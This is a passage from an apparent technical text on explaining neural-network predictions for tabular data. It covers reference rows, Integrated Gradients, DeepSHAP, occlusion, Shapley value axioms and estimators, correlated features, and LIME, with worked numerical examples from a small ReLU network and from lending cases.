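Any single reference row can be criticized as arbitrary. Expected gradients, also called GradSHAP, computes Integrated Gradients with many training rows as references and averages the results. DeepSHAP does the same with DeepLIFT. The shares then add up to the prediction minus the average output for the reference rows. Both methods approximate Shapley values, the subject of the next section.

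The average row of a table may also be impossible, with values such as 1.7 children or one-third membership in a district. Using a sample of real rows instead ensures that the starting points are possible, but the straight lines between rows can still pass through combinations of values that never occur.

Two reference rows are enough to show the calculation in the example network. Their average is (1, 2, 1), as before.

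| Reference row | Its output | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4, 1) | 15 | 3.3 | −11.4 | −0.9 | −9 |
| (2, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 8.5 | 2.65 | −4.7 | −0.45 | −2.5 |

The result differs from the (2.4, −3.6, −0.8) for the average row, partly because the average output is 8.5, not 8. Averaging also hides that x2 lowers the output compared with the first row and raises it compared with the second.

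Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, found a real case of this in a model of hourly bicycle rentals that used boosted trees instead of a neural network. They used Shapley values to explain one prediction of 210 rentals. Averaged over the reference rows, the hour of the day received a share of only 3 rentals. But in more than 60% of the comparisons with a single reference row, the hour had the largest share of any feature, sometimes positive and sometimes negative. They recommend looking at the spread of the shares across reference rows as well as the mean.

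The spread also determines how many reference rows an analyst needs. For N randomly chosen rows, Merrick and Taly give the 95% confidence interval of a share as its mean plus or minus 1.96·SD/√N, where SD is the standard deviation of the share over the reference rows. Halving the interval therefore takes four times as many rows. With 100 rows, the hour's share was −10, with an interval from −36 to 15, while the full test set gave an interval from 0.0 to 5.1.

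Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *BASED-XAI*, found smaller samples sufficient. Across all their datasets, DeepSHAP ranked features similarly with 50 rows and with the full training data. But they ranked features for the whole dataset, which averages out much of the noise in single rows. An applicant who receives one explanation doesn't benefit from that averaging, so the bicycle example is a better guide for her.

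### Which reference suits a table

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" This leaves a lot of room, as the example row shows when the reference changes and the method (Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT) stays the same:

| Reference | Output there | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero row (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 6 |
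| Average row (1, 2, 1) | 8 | 2.4 | −3.6 | −0.8 | −2 |
| A high-scoring row (4, 3, 1) | 15 | −1.25 | −7 | −0.75 | −9 |

The share of x1 is positive in the first two lines because 3 is above 0 and 1, and negative in the third because 3 is below 4. A negative share can mean that a feature that raises the output is below its reference, or that a feature that lowers the output is above its reference. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) criticises the common practice of keeping only absolute values and argues that the sign should have a clear meaning relative to the reference. Printing the reference value beside each share would make that meaning much clearer.

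Zero remains a popular reference point. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark of small networks with known attributions, uses it by default because people typically consider it neutral. Zero may suit artificial data, but it fails in some real tables. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports that a zero reference gave poor attributions for a model of particle collisions, while an average over background events consistently gave more reasonable ones. Background events are the ordinary collisions that physicists want to tell apart from interesting ones. Hameed and colleagues consider the median of each column more meaningful than zero. For skewed columns such as income, the median is also closer than the mean to a typical person's value.

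Haug and colleagues ran the broadest test on tables, with five datasets on human movement, card fraud, crime in communities, spam and criminal reoffending. They combined four attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, with six kinds of reference:

- a constant, such as zero
- a sample of training rows
- the row itself plus random noise
- a blurred version of the row, borrowed from image analysis
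- random values drawn evenly from each column's range
- the training row furthest from the one to explain

For each combination, they replaced the features with the largest shares with random noise and recorded the drop in the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that allows for classes of unequal size. A large drop suggests that the method identified features that matter to the network.

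No reference was best in every case. On average across the datasets, the first four did well, while evenly drawn values and the furthest row often did no better than a random reference. Haug and colleagues suspect that these two produce rows unlike the real data. They had standardised the continuous columns beforehand, so a constant of zero was the mean of each of these columns. The constant's good result is therefore not evidence for using zero in a raw table.

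Hameed and colleagues have other criticisms of the experiment by Haug and colleagues, which drew only 10 rows for references that need a sample, included references from image analysis that don't suit tables, and used a single kind of noise to test them all. The measure also changes features one after another and ignores interactions between them, as Haug and colleagues acknowledge. The finding that evenly drawn values fail seems the most reliable, because Merrick and Taly found a case that shows how this happens.

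A model gave a low estimate of the chance that a particular person earns more than $50,000 a year. When that estimate was explained using reference values drawn evenly from each column's range, capital gains received a share of −0.79 and no other feature received more than 0.04 in either direction. Like over 90% of the people in the data, this person had no capital gains. But an even draw from the column's range almost never yields exactly zero, so nearly every reference person had capital gains, often large ones. With reference values from the real data, the share for capital gains was −0.03.

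The comparison group can be narrower than the whole dataset. Merrick and Taly explained why a lending model, again boosted trees, rejected a borrower with a high income. The model predicted a default risk of 0.28 for her, and Merrick and Taly assumed a threshold that accepts the safest 15% of applications.

| Feature | Compared with all applicants | Compared with accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
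| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Average prediction for the group | 0.14 | 0.05 |

Recently opened accounts rank first in both columns. Her debt, credit score and income look irrelevant in the first comparison but together account for almost a third of the gap in the second. Merrick and Taly prefer the second because a rejected applicant wants to know what separates her from people who got the loan, and comparing her with other rejected applicants doesn't help.

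Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on notices of credit refusal, a lender may select the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average. The lender may use the average of all applicants or of those whose total score was at or slightly above the passing minimum. It may also use other methods that produce substantially similar results.

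The second group is narrower than Merrick and Taly's because it leaves out applicants who passed easily. Comparing a rejected applicant with them would show how she differs from an ideal borrower, but she needs to know how she missed the threshold. A sample of barely accepted applicants can serve as the reference rows for expected gradients or DeepSHAP. A single "typical approved applicant" made of column medians is simpler, but no real applicant may have that combination of values.

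A feature that equals its reference value receives an attribution of exactly zero, whichever reference the analyst chooses. This is useful when she fills in missing incomes with the average income. A filled-in income receives no attribution if the reference is the average row, but with a reference of zero it is treated as if the applicant had stated it.

### Categories, and adding their columns together

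Categories have no natural zero at all. Haug and colleagues give the example of a feature with the unordered codes 0, 1, 2 and 3, where a zero reference means the category that happens to have the number 0. The mean of such codes is no better, since district 1.5 doesn't exist. The common codings place zero differently:

| Coding | Columns for 12 districts | Meaning of all zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Label: each district gets a number | 1 | The district with the number 0 |
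| One-hot: one column per district | 12 | No district at all |
| Dummy: as one-hot, but without one of the columns | 11 | The district without a column |
| Binary: the district's number in binary digits | 4 | The district with the number 0, if there is one |

When a coding splits a feature into several columns, Koenen and Wright sum the columns' attributions to get one number per feature. Hameed and colleagues do the same for one-hot columns. Summing preserves the total, so a complete attribution remains complete.

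A linear example shows why the sum is more informative than its parts. Suppose there are three districts, A, B and C, with weights of 0.5, 2 and −1, and they contain 50%, 30% and 20% of the applicants. An applicant from A has the one-hot code (1, 0, 0), and the average of the columns is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Measured from this average, the shares are

- A: 0.5·(1 − 0.5) = 0.25
- B: 2·(0 − 0.3) = −0.6
- C: −1·(0 − 0.2) = 0.2

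B has the largest share, although the applicant doesn't live there. The shares add up to −0.15, which is the effect of living in A compared with the average over all applicants' districts. A's weight is 0.5, and the average weight is 0.25 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.65. The analyst has to add the shares before taking an absolute value, because their separate absolute values add up to 1.05, seven times the size of the actual effect.

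With a zero reference, district A's attribution is its weight, 0.5, but this number is arbitrary. Every applicant lives in exactly one district, so adding 10 to all three district weights and subtracting 10 from the bias leaves every prediction the same. A's attribution would rise to 10.5 with the zero reference, while the three district columns' attributions measured from the average would still sum to −0.15.

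Dummy coding has a similar weakness. If the analyst drops the column for A, the other weights become 1.5 and −1.5, and an applicant from A, whose code is (0, 0), gets a share of zero. If she drops C instead, the same applicant gets a share of 1.5. If she measures from the column averages, the applicant's shares for the two remaining columns sum to −0.15 in both cases.

The most common category can serve as a reference, and it is at least a real category. Hameed and colleagues use it differently, as a replacement value when they remove a categorical feature to test an attribution. They also tested the effect of adding the one-hot columns together. They put four columns of random numbers, which no good attribution should rank highly, into each dataset. The highest-ranked random column ranked lower after they combined the one-hot columns.

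### How scaling and coding affect the methods

Koenen and Wright tested common ways of preparing the data in a simulation where they knew each feature's true effect. They generated the target from 12 independent features of equal strength plus random noise:

Y = β0 + g(X1)·β1 + … + g(X12)·β12 + ε

Koenen and Wright drew the numerical features from normal distributions with means between −2 and 2, and g was linear, piecewise linear or a function with jumps. They left these features unscaled, standardised them or divided them by their largest absolute value (max-abs scaling). In separate runs, all 12 features were categorical, with either 4 or 12 categories each, and they tried label, one-hot, dummy and binary coding. They repeated every setting 200 times, each time training a ReLU network with three hidden layers and explaining 1,000 test rows. They measured the correlation, over those rows,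 between a feature's attributions and its true effects g(x_i)·β_i.

Standardising and one-hot coding worked best. The other ways of preparing the data mainly harmed methods that measure contributions relative to zero, including gradient times input, LRP-0, and Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT with a zero reference.

| Preparation | Methods it harmed |
|---|---|
| No scaling | Methods with a zero reference, increasingly so for non-linear effects |
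| Max-abs scaling | The same |
| Label coding | Methods with a zero reference |
| Dummy coding | LRP-αβ, a variant of LRP that weights positive and negative amounts differently |

Two groups of methods had trouble however the data were prepared. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which measure sensitivity, failed throughout. Gradient times input and LRP-0 did well for linear effects but were worse and less stable for non-linear ones, even on standardised data. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT improved once the column means served as the reference. Their results then hardly differed from those of expected gradients and DeepSHAP, which had high correlations in every setting.

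No scaling and max-abs scaling probably did similar damage because both leave zero where it was in the raw data. Koenen and Wright did not test the 0–1 scaling that Oh uses, which puts zero at the column's minimum. For most columns, the minimum is further from the centre of the data than the mean is, so the same problem would probably occur.

For numerical features, the networks' accuracy can't explain the differences. With jumps, for example, the networks accounted for 57% of the target's variance without scaling, 60% with standardising and 57% with max-abs scaling. For features with 12 categories, accuracy might explain some of the differences, since the networks accounted for 48% of the variance with one-hot coding, 42% with binary coding and 37% with the other two. A network that has learned the effects less well will have less accurate attributions, whichever method computes them.

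The correlation also ignores constant shifts. If a feature's true effect is linear, the shares β_i·x_i and β_i·(x_i − mean) both correlate perfectly with it, although they have opposite signs whenever x_i lies between zero and the mean. Two methods could therefore both score perfectly in the simulation and still disagree the way NNexplainer and SHAP do about lstat. Koenen and Wright trace much of the disagreement between methods to such differences in reference point.

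## Removing features: occlusion and Shapley values

Oh's second premise is that each term in the weighted sum is what its feature adds to the prediction. An obvious test is to take the feature away and run the network again. Occlusion replaces one feature with its reference value, keeps the rest of the row and records the change in output:

φ_i = f(x) − f(x with x′_i in place of x_i)

The method comes from image analysis, where Zeiler and Fergus covered part of a photograph with a grey patch and observed the probability of the correct class. For the example network, with the average row (1, 2, 1) as the reference, it takes three extra runs:

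| Feature replaced | New row | Output | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| x2 | (3, 2, 0) | 9 | 6 − 9 = −3 |
| x3 | (3, 1, 1) | 6 | 6 − 6 = 0 |

Each number is a correct answer to a what-if question. If x2 had been average, for example, the prediction would have been 9 instead of 6. But the three numbers don't divide up the prediction, because they add up to 0 and the difference to explain is −2.

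Ancona and colleagues showed in 2017 that an occlusion score, like an Integrated Gradients score, equals an average gradient multiplied by a distance, but with only one feature changing. As x1 rises from 1 to 3 while x2 and x3 keep the row's values, the second unit switches off halfway. The gradient for x1 is 1 before that point and 2 after it, so it averages 1.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 3.

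### Interaction between features

The sum is also wrong if an analyst starts from the average row, where the output is 8, and changes one feature at a time to its value in the explained row. Changing only x1 raises the output by 2, changing only x2 lowers it by 4, and changing only x3 lowers it by 1. These effects add up to −3, which is 1 too low.

The missing 1 comes from the second unit, whose weighted sum is 4 at the average row. The new values of x1, x2 and x3 lower this sum by 2, 2 and 1, or 5 in total, but ReLU stops the unit's output at zero, so it falls by only 4. Any two of the changes lower the sum by at most 4, so ReLU has no effect until all three are in place. The +1 is an interaction, a part of the output that arises only when several features change together:

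−2 = 2 − 4 − 1 + 1

Occlusion counts this +1 interaction three times, because resetting any one feature to its average removes the interaction along with the feature's own effect. The attributions are therefore 2 + 1, −4 + 1 and −1 + 1.

The bias-free version of the network directly tests Oh's second premise. NNexplainer divided its output of 8 into 6 for x1 and 2 for x2, measured from zero. Starting from the zero row, x1 alone raises the output to 6 and x2 alone raises it to 4, but together they raise it to 8, not 10. On its own, x2 activates the second unit and gains 2 there, but x1 switches that unit off. NNexplainer subtracts this lost 2 entirely from x2's share. Subtracting it from x1's share instead would give 4 and 4, which also add up to 8. The premise therefore fails for this row, because the −2 comes from x1 and x2 together but has to be included in the numbers listed for the individual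 features.

Occlusion can be quite misleading when features interact. The output of the network by Shrikumar and colleagues stops rising once the sum of its two inputs exceeds 1. If both inputs are 1 and the reference is zero, removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both attributions are zero, even though removing both lowers the output to 0. A credit score could behave like this if either a high income or large savings were enough to reach its maximum. Attributions can also add up to too much. Suppose a lender caps loans at the lower of two limits, 3 and 1. Replacing either limit with zero lowers the cap from 1 to 0, so each limit receives an attribution of 1, and the total is 2 although the cap fell by only 1.

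Removing features in groups also changes the attributions, as Ancona and colleagues illustrated by covering parts of images with grey patches of different sizes. In a table, columns that jointly encode one categorical variable should be removed together.

### Averaging over all orders

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a payout among players who earned it together. For attribution, the features are the players, and the payout is the difference between the prediction and the output at the reference. The calculation needs the output for every set S of features that keep the row's values while the others take their reference values. This output is v(S), and for the example row the eight sets give:

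| Features from the row | Output v(S) | Features from the row | Output v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | x1 and x2 | 6 |
| x1 | 10 | x1 and x3 | 9 |
| x2 | 4 | x2 and x3 | 3 |
| x3 | 7 | all | 6 |

The next step is to add the features one after another and record how much each one changes the output. There are six possible orders:

| Order | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 2 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
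| x1, x3, x2 | 2 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 2 | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 3 | −4 | −1 | −2 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 2 | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 3 | −4 | −1 | −2 |
| Average | 7/3 | −11/3 | −2/3 | −2 |

Every line adds up to −2, so the averages do too. In each order, the last feature receives the interaction of +1. Each feature is last in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the interaction.

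Many orders repeat the same comparison. With p features, grouping them gives the usual formula:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|!·(p − |S| − 1)!/p!] · (v(S with i) − v(S))

The sum runs over all sets S without feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two. For x1 this gives

φ1 = (1/3)·(10 − 8) + (1/6)·(6 − 4) + (1/6)·(9 − 7) + (1/3)·(6 − 3) = 7/3

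Measured from the average row, the methods differ only in how they treat the interaction:

| Method | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum | Treatment of the +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding one feature to the average row | 2 | −4 | −1 | −3 | Left out |
| Occlusion | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | Counted three times |
| Shapley values | 2.33 | −3.67 | −0.67 | −2 | Split equally |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.4 | −3.6 | −0.8 | −2 | Split 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |

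Integrated Gradients splits the +1 in proportion to how much each feature lowers the second unit's sum (2, 2 and 1). Neither split describes the network more accurately.

The Shapley value of x3 is −2/3, even though replacing x3 alone leaves the prediction for this row at 6. The value is negative because x3 lowers the output in the orders where the second unit is still active. An applicant who wants to know whether a different x3 would have changed her result needs the occlusion value, which is 0, rather than the Shapley value.

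### Four axioms and what they leave open

The case for Shapley values rests mainly on a uniqueness theorem. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, list four properties, usually called axioms, that only Shapley values satisfy together:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to v(all) − v(none), which is completeness.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same difference to every set get equal shares.
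- **Dummy:** a feature that makes no difference to any set gets zero.
- **Linearity:** if two games add up to a third, so do their shares.

Linearity lets an analyst check the example one unit at a time. The first unit is active in all eight rows, so it behaves like a weighted sum and contributes 2·(2, −1, 0) = (4, −2, 0). The second unit contributes (−5/3, −5/3, −2/3), and the two lists add up to (7/3, −11/3, −2/3).

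In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derive the same formula from a different list of properties. The main one is consistency, which requires that a feature's share not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every set as before. They named their framework SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and argued that any additive method that gives other values violates completeness or consistency.

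However, the theorem applies only after an analyst has constructed v. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) describe several ways to construct v that give very different results for the same prediction, and conclude that this choice makes the uniqueness result meaningless. They call the version in the example, which uses one reference row, Baseline Shapley. Averaging it over many reference rows gives another version.

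The theorem also uses only the outputs for the eight sets, so it cannot rule out methods that use the points between them, such as Integrated Gradients. According to *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, linearity, symmetry and a version of the dummy axiom, all stated for the network itself.

One practical reason to prefer Shapley values is that they give nearly identical rows nearly identical attributions. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) adds this property, continuity, to the axioms. In the earlier example, the output is the lower of two loan limits and the reference is zero. If the limits are 1.00 and 1.01, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first, and if they are 1.01 and 1.00, it gives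 all the credit to the second. Shapley values give each limit half the output in both cases. They are averages of network outputs, so they can't jump unless the output does.

### Estimating the values

With p features there are 2^p sets. Ancona and colleagues note that computing Shapley values exactly is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method keeps computing time from growing explosively as features are added, and they put the practical limit at 20 to 25 features. Fast exact methods exist for linear models and decision trees, but for an arbitrary network the analyst has to evaluate all the sets or estimate the values.

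Many tables are small enough for the exact calculation. Oh's housing network has 13 features and therefore 8,192 sets, which a small network can evaluate quickly. One hundred reference rows would raise this to about 819,000 runs per explanation. These are the approximate numbers of runs for a single reference row:

| Method | 13 features | 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 14 | 101 |
| 100 random orders | 1,202 | 9,902 |
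| Regression on 10 sets per feature | 130 | 1,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 8,192 | 1.3·10^30 |

**Sampling orders.** Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method averages a feature's contribution over randomly drawn orders instead of all of them, and fills in removed features from training rows. In the example network, x1 contributes 2 in four of the six orders and 3 in the other two, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 0.47. An average over 100 random orders would typically differ from the exact average, 7/3, by about 0.05. Each complete order gives a contribution for every feature, and these contributions always add up to the right total, so a correct sum isn't evidence that enough orders were sampled.

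**KernelSHAP.** Lundberg and Lee's best-known estimator fits a linear formula to the outputs for different sets:

v(S) ≈ φ0 + the sum of φ_j over the features j in S

It works as follows:

1. Fix φ0 at the output for the empty set, and require the shares to add up to v(all) − v(none).
2. Draw some of the remaining sets and run the network on each.
3. Find the shares that minimise the squared errors of the formula, giving each set the weight (p − 1)/(C·|S|·(p − |S|)), where C is the number of sets of that size.

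With these weights and all the sets, the best fit is exactly the list of Shapley values. In the example network, all six remaining sets have a weight of 1/3, and the fit looks like this:

| Features from the row | Change from 8 | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 2.33 |
| x2 | −4 | −3.67 |
| x3 | −1 | −0.67 |
| x1 and x2 | −2 | −1.33 |
| x1 and x3 | 1 | 1.67 |
| x2 and x3 | −5 | −4.33 |

A linear formula can't fit exactly because it has no interaction term. The fit therefore spreads the +1 over sets where the interaction has not yet occurred.

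The weights differ more when there are more features: with 13, a set of one feature weighs 462 times as much as a set of six. Aas and colleagues explain that the software therefore draws sets with probabilities proportional to their weights, then gives the drawn sets equal weight. Regression uses each run to estimate the shares of all features, so it needs fewer runs than sampling separately for each feature. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that averaging over orders works well for small or nearly linear models, but that regression is much more accurate for a dense decision tree over 10 features.

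**Leverage SHAP.** *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) draws feature sets according to their leverage scores. A leverage score measures how much a row of a regression can influence the fit. In this regression, where each row is a feature set, all sets of the same size have the same score, and the scores for each size add up to the same total. The method therefore picks a size at random and then a set of that size. With 13 features, plain KernelSHAP takes 35% of its draws from sets of 1 or 12 features, compared with 17% for Leverage SHAP.

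Musco and Witter prove that a number of runs roughly proportional to p·log p gives, with high probability, a fit almost as good as the one from all the sets. The accuracy of the resulting shares depends on how well the best linear formula matches the outputs. Strong interactions weaken the guarantee, and in the experiments all the regression-based estimators did worse as the linear match got worse. In 2025, Tyler Chen and colleagues proved a guarantee for KernelSHAP as well.

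On eight datasets, Leverage SHAP's error was about half that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP software. The older refinements in optimised KernelSHAP reduce the error more. On a dataset about crime in communities, with 10 runs per feature, the mean relative squared error was 0.118 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. One of the older refinements, drawing each set of features together with its complement (the features it leaves out), reduced the error by a factor of about four or more on its own.

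Musco and Witter tested the estimators on boosted trees because exact Shapley values are easy to compute for trees. The estimators use only the model's outputs, so their ranking may well carry over to neural networks, but the size of their errors may not.

DeepSHAP and expected gradients save time by working inside the network, but they introduce further approximation. DeepSHAP combines Shapley values layer by layer, although Ancona and colleagues point out that Shapley values don't generally obey a chain rule. Their method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, uses the fact that a Shapley value is an average over set sizes. For x1 in the example, the average contribution is 2 when it joins no other feature, 2 when it joins one and 3 when it joins two, and the mean of these is 7/3. For each size, the method estimates the network's average output with and without the feature. It does this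 by treating the inputs as random and passing their means and variances through the layers, rather than by drawing sets. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of features, and on three datasets the results were closer to the exact values than those of existing attribution methods.

### When columns are correlated

All these estimators take v as given. The harder question is which values the removed features should take when columns are correlated, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls it a source of controversy. There are two main answers:

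- Independent replacement takes the missing values from training rows without regard to the known features. Papers also call it marginal or interventional.
- Conditional replacement takes them only from rows that match the known features, so that v(S) is the average output given those features. Papers also call it observational.

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional replacement, but to compute it, they assume that the features are independent. When columns are correlated, they therefore calculate a different quantity from the one they defined.

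An example with two columns, x1 and x2, shows what each side objects to. Half the rows are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1). Network A returns x1 and does not use x2, as in an example by Janzing and colleagues. Network B returns 11·x1 − 10·x2. Both return 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), so they agree on every row that can occur. For the row (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, which leaves 0.5 to divide between the columns.

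| Network and replacement | Only x1 known | Only x2 known | Share of x1 | Share of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, independent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, conditional | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B, independent | 6 | −4.5 | 5.5 | −5 |
| B, conditional | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Conditional replacement gives x2 half the credit in Network A, even though the network never uses x2. Independent replacement avoids this, but in Network B it produces shares of 5.5 and −5 for a difference of 0.5. Those shares depend on the network's outputs of 11 for (1, 0) and −10 for (0, 1). Neither row appears in the data, so no training example constrained these outputs, and a second training run could have produced completely different ones.

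**The case for conditioning.** Aas and colleagues want v(S) to represent what one would expect the model to predict if only the features in S were known. The conditional average is the best guess in that it has the smallest expected squared error. In Network A, anyone who learns that x2 is 1 knows that the prediction is 1, so x2 carries information about the prediction. Aas and colleagues warn that assuming independence can give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. By "wrong" they mean far from the conditional values, so the warning is convincing only to those who already accept those values as the standard.

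Frye and colleagues separately raised the objection about impossible rows. It is strongest for neural networks, because their outputs far from the training data can be almost anything.

**The case for independent replacement.** Janzing and colleagues distinguish an applicant's real attributes from the values entered into the program. In the world, income may influence loan size, but inside the program each entry is a separate cause of the output. To find an entry's effect, the analyst sets it by hand and leaves the others as they would naturally be. This is an intervention in the causal-inference sense, and independent replacement computes its average effect. The analyst draws the missing values jointly from real rows, which preserves the relationships among them but breaks their link to the known features.

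Sundararajan and Najmi warn that conditional replacement could mislead a fairness audit. If a lender has deliberately kept a protected attribute out of a model, the method may still assign it a large share and lead an auditor to believe that the model uses it. Their linear model of diabetes progression, trained on 442 patients, used only 3 of its 10 features. Conditional replacement gave non-zero shares to the other 7, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero. Conditional Shapley values do satisfy the dummy axiom for v, because v changes when x2 becomes known. However, most users would assume that the axiom applies to the network, and here it doesn't.

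Conditional averages are also hard to estimate. If only exact matches in the training data count, a row's value in a continuous column such as income may match no other row. If this is true of every column, fixing any one feature leaves only the row itself, and the conditional average equals its prediction. The first feature in every order then receives the whole difference between the prediction and the overall average, so averaging over the orders gives all features the same share, whatever the network computes. Accepting near matches avoids this, but Sundararajan and Najmi got different attributions with tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations and found no clear way to choose between them. Other methods assume a distribution, such as the multivariate normal, and the explanation depends on that assumption.

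### Explaining the model or the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that each side is right for a different purpose. It uses linear models, where the difference is easy to calculate. With independent replacement, the share of feature i is β_i·(x_i − mean_i), whatever the correlations. Conditioning moves credit between correlated columns. For example, suppose the model is x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, the row is (1, 1, 1), and the features are standardised and normally distributed. If the features are independent, both methods give (1, 2, 3). If x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.9, the conditional values become (1, 2.45, 2.55), while the values from independent replacement stay the same.

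For loans, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lender LendingClub to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, then replaced up to 10 of them with their averages, one after another, and measured the predicted risk. Following the ranking from independent replacement lowered the risk much more. This was almost bound to happen, because independent replacement simulates changing one entry while keeping the rest. The result confirms that independent replacement is the right tool for explaining how the bank's model responds to an entry. It doesn't show what would happen if an applicant raised her real income, which could also change other columns.

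For biology, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one column from a correlated group and drop the others. Rankings based on conditional Shapley values contained more of the 40 true genes than rankings based on independent replacement. Spreading credit over correlated genes is useful here because a researcher looking for genes to test further doesn't care which one the lasso picked. But independent replacement worked about as well with a different linear model, one that spreads its weights over correlated columns. This took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours. Changing the model may be more practical than changing the attribution method, at least for this kind of task.

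Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, so an auditor can't treat that credit as proof of use. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality on data from 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. When they included body mass index in the conditional calculation, it received credit and the other features' shares shrank. Sundararajan and Najmi would call this a false alarm. Chen and colleagues think it might help detect when a model depends indirectly on an excluded attribute, though they note that a simple analysis of correlations can also find such proxies.

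*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third kind of replacement, which intervenes on the known features and lets the others respond according to a causal diagram. In the two-column example, if x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 also makes x1 equal to 1, and Network A's shares are 0.25 each. If x1 causes x2, or if something else causes both, setting x2 has no effect on x1, and the shares are 0.5 and 0. The shares therefore reflect causal relationships in the world as well as the network's behavior, but the analyst has to know the causal diagram, which can rarely be inferred from a table of data alone.

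Reporting correlated columns together avoids much of the dispute. In the two-column example, the shares add up to 0.5 for both networks and both kinds of replacement. In the model with three features, x2 and x3 together receive 5 whatever their correlation. Aas and colleagues also propose combining the Shapley values of dependent features into one number per group. Alternatively, the analyst can treat each group as a single player, so that its columns are always kept or removed together. If the groups are independent of each other, independent and conditional replacement then give the same values. For a loan applicant, "income and loan size" might get one share, with no breakdown between the two.

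## Fitting a simple model around one row: LIME

KernelSHAP fits a linear formula to the network's outputs because, with the right weights, the fit returns Shapley values. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits one because people can read it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that a model too complicated to summarise as a whole may still be nearly linear close to one row. A simple model that imitates it there, called a surrogate, can then explain the prediction. For a table, the procedure is as follows:

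1. Draw a few thousand artificial rows.
2. Run the network on each one and record the output.
3. Give each artificial row a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the row to explain, such as e^(−D²/(2ν²)). The constant ν is the kernel width, and it sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Select a small number of features with the lasso, which drops weak ones.
5. Fit a weighted linear model to the outputs using only these features, and read its coefficients as the explanation.

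For classifiers, Ribeiro and colleagues explain the probability of a class instead of its logit.

MathWorks' *Interpret Deep Network Predictions on Tabular Data Using LIME* applies LIME to a network with five ReLU units that classifies iris flowers from four measurements. When limited to two features, LIME selects a low petal length and a high sepal width for setosa flowers. The example checks this against a plot of the data, in which setosa petals are much shorter than those of the other species. The plot confirms that petal length separates the species, but not that the network relied on it for these flowers.

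### Neighbourhood size in the example network

Suppose an analyst adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to each feature of the row (3, 1, 0), weights all the artificial rows equally and fits an ordinary linear model with all three features. With very many artificial rows, she gets:

| σ | Slopes for x1, x2 and x3 | Surrogate's output at the row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (2.00, 2.00, 0.00) | 6.00 |
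| 1 | (1.62, 2.65, 0.34) | 6.57 |
| 2 | (1.29, 2.55, 0.42) | 7.91 |

With noise of 0.1, almost no artificial rows activate the second unit, so the surrogate recovers the network's exact formula for this region, 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2. With noise of 1, the fit also includes rows where the second unit adds to the output, so all three slopes change and the surrogate's prediction moves away from the network's prediction of 6.

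Weighting samples with a kernel has the same effect as reducing the standard deviation of the noise. Noise with standard deviation s and a kernel of width ν give the same fit as equally weighted samples with noise of standard deviation σ = s·ν/√(s² + ν²).

A larger neighbourhood can even reverse a sign. At the row (−1, 1, 0), only the second unit is active, and x1 lowers the output:

| σ | Slope for x1 at (−1, 1, 0) |
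|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.41 |
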